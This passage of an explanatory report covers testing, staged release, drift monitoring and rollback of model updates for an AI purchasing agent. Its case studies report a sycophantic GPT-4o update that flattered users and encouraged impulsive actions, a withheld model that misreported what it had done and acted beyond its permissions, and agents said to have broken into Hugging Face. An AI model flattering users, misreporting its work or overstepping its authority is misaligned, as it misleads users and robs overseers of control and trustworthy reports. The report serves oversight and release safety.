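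Song's rule that a forced migration must pass the same checks as a voluntary change is therefore right in principle, but the operator also has to decide what to do if the new version fails and the old one is gone. A device company can usually refuse a bad change and keep selling the approved version. The purchasing agent's operator may have to choose between an agent that failed its tests and no agent at all, so it should plan a fallback before the deadline.

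None of these practices specifies which social behaviour an operator should preserve. Cooperation, trust and bargaining do not appear in SR 26-2, the OCC's 16 components or the three parts of an FDA plan. US lending law comes closest, because it forbids banks to treat credit applicants differently on grounds such as race or sex, but it doesn't determine how forgiving a bank should be.

A bank might use an agent to agree repayment plans with customers who have missed a payment. Suppose the old version grants an extension to 60% of first-time late payers, and an update reduces this to 40% in every customer group. Each repayment plan is still correct, and the agent stays within its permissions. The bank could document the agent's purpose, test its accuracy and monitor its errors without noticing the change. It would notice only if someone had listed the extension rate as a behaviour to preserve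 and set a margin for it.

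## Releasing, monitoring and rolling back an update

An update that has passed its tests and been approved has never dealt with a real supplier. Software teams often release a new version in stages, so that a fault affects few customers before someone notices it. The purchasing agent's operator can do the same, starting with a stage in which the new version can't affect anyone.

### Running beside the old version

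In a shadow run, both versions receive every supplier message, but only the old version's replies go out. The control program intercepts and stores the new version's emails and orders. After two weeks, the operator can compare how the two versions responded to the same messages.

This resembles a replay of recorded cases, except that the ordering system shows current stock levels, so nobody has to reconstruct the levels from June. It also tests the model as the provider is serving it that week. The operator pays for two models during the run.

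The main weakness of a shadow run is that suppliers never respond to the new version's moves. Suppose the old agent and a supplier both play tit-for-tat and cooperate every month. The new version would also cooperate in the first month, but would then defect after one in ten of the supplier's cooperative moves and after every supplier defection. In a shadow run, the supplier sees only the old agent's moves and keeps cooperating, so the new version cooperates 90% of the time. In live use, the supplier would retaliate, the new version would retaliate in turn, and its cooperation rate would fall to about 59% by the tenth month and 53% by the twelfth.

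The new version also responds to conversations already shaped by the old version's replies. If the new version would have opened with a lower offer, the operator never sees how the supplier would have responded. A shadow run is therefore good at catching false statements about stock or odd first replies, but it can't show how a relationship would develop.

### Giving the new version some of the suppliers

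In the next stage, the new version handles live dealings with a few suppliers. The operator should assign each supplier to one version instead of splitting its messages between the two. If a foundry dealt with a strict new version on Monday and a lenient old one on Tuesday, it would react to the mixture, and nobody could tell which version had caused the reaction. The first group should include a large supplier and a small one, but no supplier that is the only source of a part.

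A plan might look like this, with invented figures.

| Stage | New version handles | Length | What stops the rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | Nobody | 2 weeks | Any false statement about stock or leak of a rival's prices |
| First group | 2 of 20 suppliers | 6 weeks | The same, or a complaint of unfair treatment that a human buyer upholds |
| Second group | 8 of 20 suppliers | 8 weeks | The same, or more than 12% of disputes passed to people |
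| Full use | All 20 suppliers | Until the next update | The same, or an alarm from the monitoring charts |

The operator has to write down exactly what "stop" means beforehand, as with the tolerance margins. Here it means that the old version takes back all the suppliers that day, and that the production planner can order this without calling a meeting.

The early stages can reveal large faults but not moderate shifts. If the factory's suppliers report 200 first short deliveries a year, two average suppliers report only two or three in six weeks. The pre-release test of the waiver rate used 1,100 cases per version. A first stage with no apparent problems therefore doesn't confirm that the rate is within its margin. The length of each stage also matters, because after six weeks a supplier that delivers monthly may have had only one chance to respond.

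### What to measure in live use

The operator needs measures that cover the suppliers' conduct as well as the agent's.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Concessions offered | Share of the gain that the agent's first offer leaves the supplier |
| Concessions returned | Share of supplier concessions that the agent answers with its own, and the reverse |
| Disputes escalated | Share that the agent passes to a human buyer, and share where the supplier asks for one |
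| Early warnings | Share of late or short deliveries that the supplier reported beforehand |
| Suppliers leaving | Requests for a quote that suppliers decline, and suppliers that stop selling to the factory |
| Differences between groups | Waiver rate for small suppliers minus the rate for large ones |

Supplier departures are the most serious sign but also the slowest to appear, and with twenty suppliers, one departure could have many causes. Declined requests for quotes and fewer early warnings should appear sooner.

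Differences between groups need careful interpretation because the samples are small. Suppose that in one quarter the agent waives 18 of 30 claims against small suppliers (60%) and 75 of 100 against large ones (75%). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide more than one time in ten. The small suppliers may also have had worse delivery records, so the gap is a reason to run matched-pair tests but does not prove unfairness.

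### Adding up small shifts

A slow or moderate shift may never make any single week's results look alarming. Quality engineers look for such shifts with a running-total chart, or CUSUM (cumulative sum).

Suppose suppliers make 25 concessions a week and the approved agent returns 90% of them, leaving 2.5 unreturned on average. Each week, the operator counts the unreturned concessions, subtracts 3, and adds the result to a running total. If the total drops below zero, the operator resets it to zero. A total of 10 or more sets off an alarm.

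The 3 is between the 2.5 expected from the approved agent and the 4 expected if the return rate has fallen to 84%. The total therefore usually stays near zero if nothing has changed, but climbs by about one a week after such a fall.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreturned concessions | 4 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Running total | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

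The alarm goes off in week 9, although no single week was extraordinary. On average, this chart takes about ten weeks to detect a fall to 84%. A rule that raised the alarm only after a week with eight or more unreturned concessions would take about 28 weeks. If the decisions are independent, each rule gives a false alarm roughly once in nine years. Decisions in one negotiation often aren't independent, so the operator should try the threshold on the old version's records first. A second chart, counting in the other direction, can detect an agent that has become too generous.

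A change in the market can look the same on the chart as a change in the agent. During a steel shortage, suppliers might offer smaller concessions, and the agent might reciprocate fewer of them even though it hasn't changed. A supplier may also have updated its own agent.

Suppliers who still deal with the old version provide a comparison. Suppose the return rate falls from 90% to 80% with the new version and from 90% to 83% with the old one. If the two groups of suppliers are similar, seven of the ten points would have been lost without the update. After full release, the operator can reverse the shadow run and let the old version process the same messages silently until the provider retires it. Once it is retired, the best check is to rerun the stored scenarios. If the model handles them as before, the market is a more likely cause of the fall than the update.

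### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's checks, but the company had to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

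The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of each user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

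Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour. OpenAI had also given the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the release checks measured it. OpenAI weighed the testers' concerns against the good results and decided to launch.

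The trial with a small group was a kind of staged release, and it failed because it relied on the wrong measures: thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. People may well give high ratings to a model that flatters them. Similarly, suppliers would give high ratings to a purchasing agent that waived every claim against them.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. A slower rollout would have exposed fewer of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, but OpenAI might not have found the fault any sooner, given what it was measuring.

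Afterwards, OpenAI added sycophancy to its release checks. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It planned an early trial for volunteers and said it would announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. It hadn't announced the April update beforehand because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

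For the purchasing agent, the equivalent would be to let an experienced buyer delay a release because the emails seem wrong. The operator can then turn the buyer's impression into a scenario and run it on both versions.

### Stopping before release

Seventeen months later, on September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing hard tasks without help, but had regressed in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

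Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved on "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). An average score across all three behaviours might have hidden the problem. An operator would face the same trade-off with a purchasing agent that closed more deals but sometimes exceeded its spending limit.

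In 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block launches. The 2026 decision is consistent with its promise to change that, but OpenAI was also under unusual pressure. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and it had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, as NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) notes.

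Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it. A business customer has the narrower concern that a model could pass OpenAI's tests for honesty and respect for authority while forgiving suppliers half as often as its predecessor.

OpenAI could also wait because it was still selling the previous Astra model. The release list at endoflife.date gives September 29 as the release date for GPT-6.1 Sol and November 17 for the next Astra model, GPT-6.2. An operator that had planned to move to GPT-6.1 Astra before a retirement deadline would have lost about a month and a half.

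### Responding to a detected change

Chishti and colleagues suggest responding to a failed check by adapting the prompt, revising the workflow or activating a fallback, and then testing the update again. An operator has a few other options, and the best choice depends on how much time it has.

Going back to the old version is usually the safest choice while the provider still offers it. The operator has to restore the old instructions and tool settings as well, because nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions. A rollback does not undo what the new version has already done, so someone should review the claims it contested and the prices it agreed to, and a human buyer should finish any dispute that is still open.

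The operator can keep the new model but limit its authority, for example by letting it draft claims for a person to approve. With 200 first short deliveries a year, this means about four decisions a week, which a buyer can manage. Having a person approve every price negotiation would be much harder.

Switching to another provider's model can change an agent's behaviour more than the update did. In Affonso's games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about twice as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model from another provider therefore needs the full test suite, and it is useful in an emergency only if the operator has tested it beforehand.

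When the new behaviour is acceptable, or every alternative is worse, the operator can tell its suppliers what will change and name a person to contact. For example, it might tell them that the agent will now ask for a delivery note with every invoice. Suppliers can then adjust without discovering the change through disputes. The notice doesn't need to reveal bargaining margins. Giving notice also doesn't make it acceptable to break a fixed requirement, since a supplier gains little from a warning that the agent may lie about its stock.

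### Can instructions restore a disposition?

Rewriting the instructions takes little time or money, and some evidence suggests it can change how a model treats others. In an October 2026 study of the centipede game, Saponara and colleagues tested instructions based on social value orientation, a measure of how much weight a person gives to other people's gains relative to their own. They took orientations measured in people who had played the game, told each of eight models to decide as someone with that orientation would, and compared the models' choices with the people's.

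The instructions brought the models' behaviour closer to people's. The average error in the probability of taking the pot fell from 0.46 to 0.28 when the game ended in an equal split, and from 0.32 to 0.24 when it ended with nothing for either player. More generous orientations generally made the models less likely to take the pot. The one exception was the last turn of the version that ended with nothing, where taking the pot is better for both players.

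Many models nevertheless kept much of their characteristic behaviour. In the version that ended with nothing, tossing a coin at every turn would have matched people's behaviour better than six of the eight instructed models did. GPT-5.4 Mini, which came closest to people in the equal-split version, had succeeded less than 23% of the time on a test of the rules, so a good match doesn't show that a model understood the situation.

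The study's target was human behaviour, not an earlier model's, so it shows that instructions can change a disposition but not that they could make GPT-5.4 pass as readily as GPT-5.1 did. The team's measurements of the models' own orientation also varied with the type of prompt and the order of the options. The operator should therefore judge a repair by the scenarios, as it would an update.

A repair can also change behaviour that was fine. Suppose the new version waives 65% of claims for a first, reported short delivery, down from 80%. The operator adds the instruction "Give the supplier's interests as much weight as the factory's." The rate might return to 80%, but the agent might also start to forgive repeat offenders and make higher opening offers. Even an instruction about length can have unwanted effects, as the complaints about Claude Code showed.

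A narrower instruction is less risky, but the model has to be able to follow it. "Waive 80% of these claims" is a poor choice because the agent handles each claim separately, without a count of how many it has waived, and might waive all of them. "Waive the claim if the supplier reported the shortage and the amount is under €500" is easier to follow and to check, but it replaces a disposition with a rule, and suppliers may learn the limit.

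After any repair, the operator has to rerun the whole suite, including the tests that the update had already passed. The GPT-4o update showed the risk of testing each adjustment only on its own.

### How long the old version remains available

The staged plan for the purchasing agent takes 16 weeks, so the retirement date limits how much of it the operator can complete. Notice periods depend on the company that hosts the model as well as the one that trained it. AWS's *Model lifecycle* describes the rules at Amazon's cloud business for models launched on or after September 7, 2026. DigitalOcean, a smaller hosting company, gives much shorter notice.

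| Provider or host | Notice or retirement rule | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, 3 months for specialised variants, and as little as 2 weeks for previews | Faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Clouds that run Claude themselves can set other dates |
| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | The period is stated separately for each model |
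| Microsoft | Retirement date set 18 months after launch | Only existing customers have access from 12 months |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days | It may follow Anthropic's or OpenAI's dates for their models |

The notice customers get can differ from the stated minimum. On October 14, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14, 2027. Its retirement page doesn't include a reason for the difference. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both GPT-4.1 and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. A customer that follows this advice may therefore change the size of its model as well as the version.

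The shutdown date Google lists for a model can depend on the service. In a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a customer reports that one Google service listed no shutdown date for the model while another listed October 20, 2026. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces Google's changelog, shows 63 days' notice for three image models. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* summarises a December 1 entry announcing automatic routing for Gemini 2.5 models. Like xAI's redirect, this routing could hide a change of model.

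Sixteen weeks fits within six months but not within 60 days, so an operator using Claude should start when a suitable replacement appears rather than wait for the notice. Anthropic publishes the earliest possible retirement date for each active model. For Claude Opus 5.5 it is September 22, 2027. For Claude Haiku 4.5, which is still active, it was October 15, 2026, so 60 days' notice could come at any time.

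An operator can also lose the ability to roll back before the old model's retirement date. Under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, which covers models launched before September 7, existing customers may lose access to a model awaiting retirement if they don't use it for 15 days. An operator that keeps an old version only for emergencies could lose it this way, but a reversed shadow run would keep it in use. OpenAI has scheduled its hosted evaluation tools to shut down on November 30, 2026, so an operator should also store its test scenarios and baselines itself.

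Some customers can keep using a model after its shutdown, but neither OpenAI nor Amazon promises this to everyone. OpenAI says developers may be able to do so by arranging dedicated capacity. AWS says requests to a retired model on Amazon's service fail unless the customer has a private arrangement with the model's provider.

In negotiations with the provider, the factory could ask for enough notice to complete its staged plan, with both versions of the model available throughout. It could also ask the provider to name the exact model in every reply, announce changes made under an existing name, and describe any training meant to alter how the model negotiates or cooperates. A provider may refuse the last request to protect its methods, but advance notice of changes reveals much less.

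Even a good contract may contain exceptions. OpenAI allows itself a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft reserves the right to retire a model on an emergency basis if it has security or compliance problems. The purchasing agent's operator therefore also needs a fallback that doesn't depend on the old model, such as a tested model from another provider or buyers who can still settle a claim themselves.
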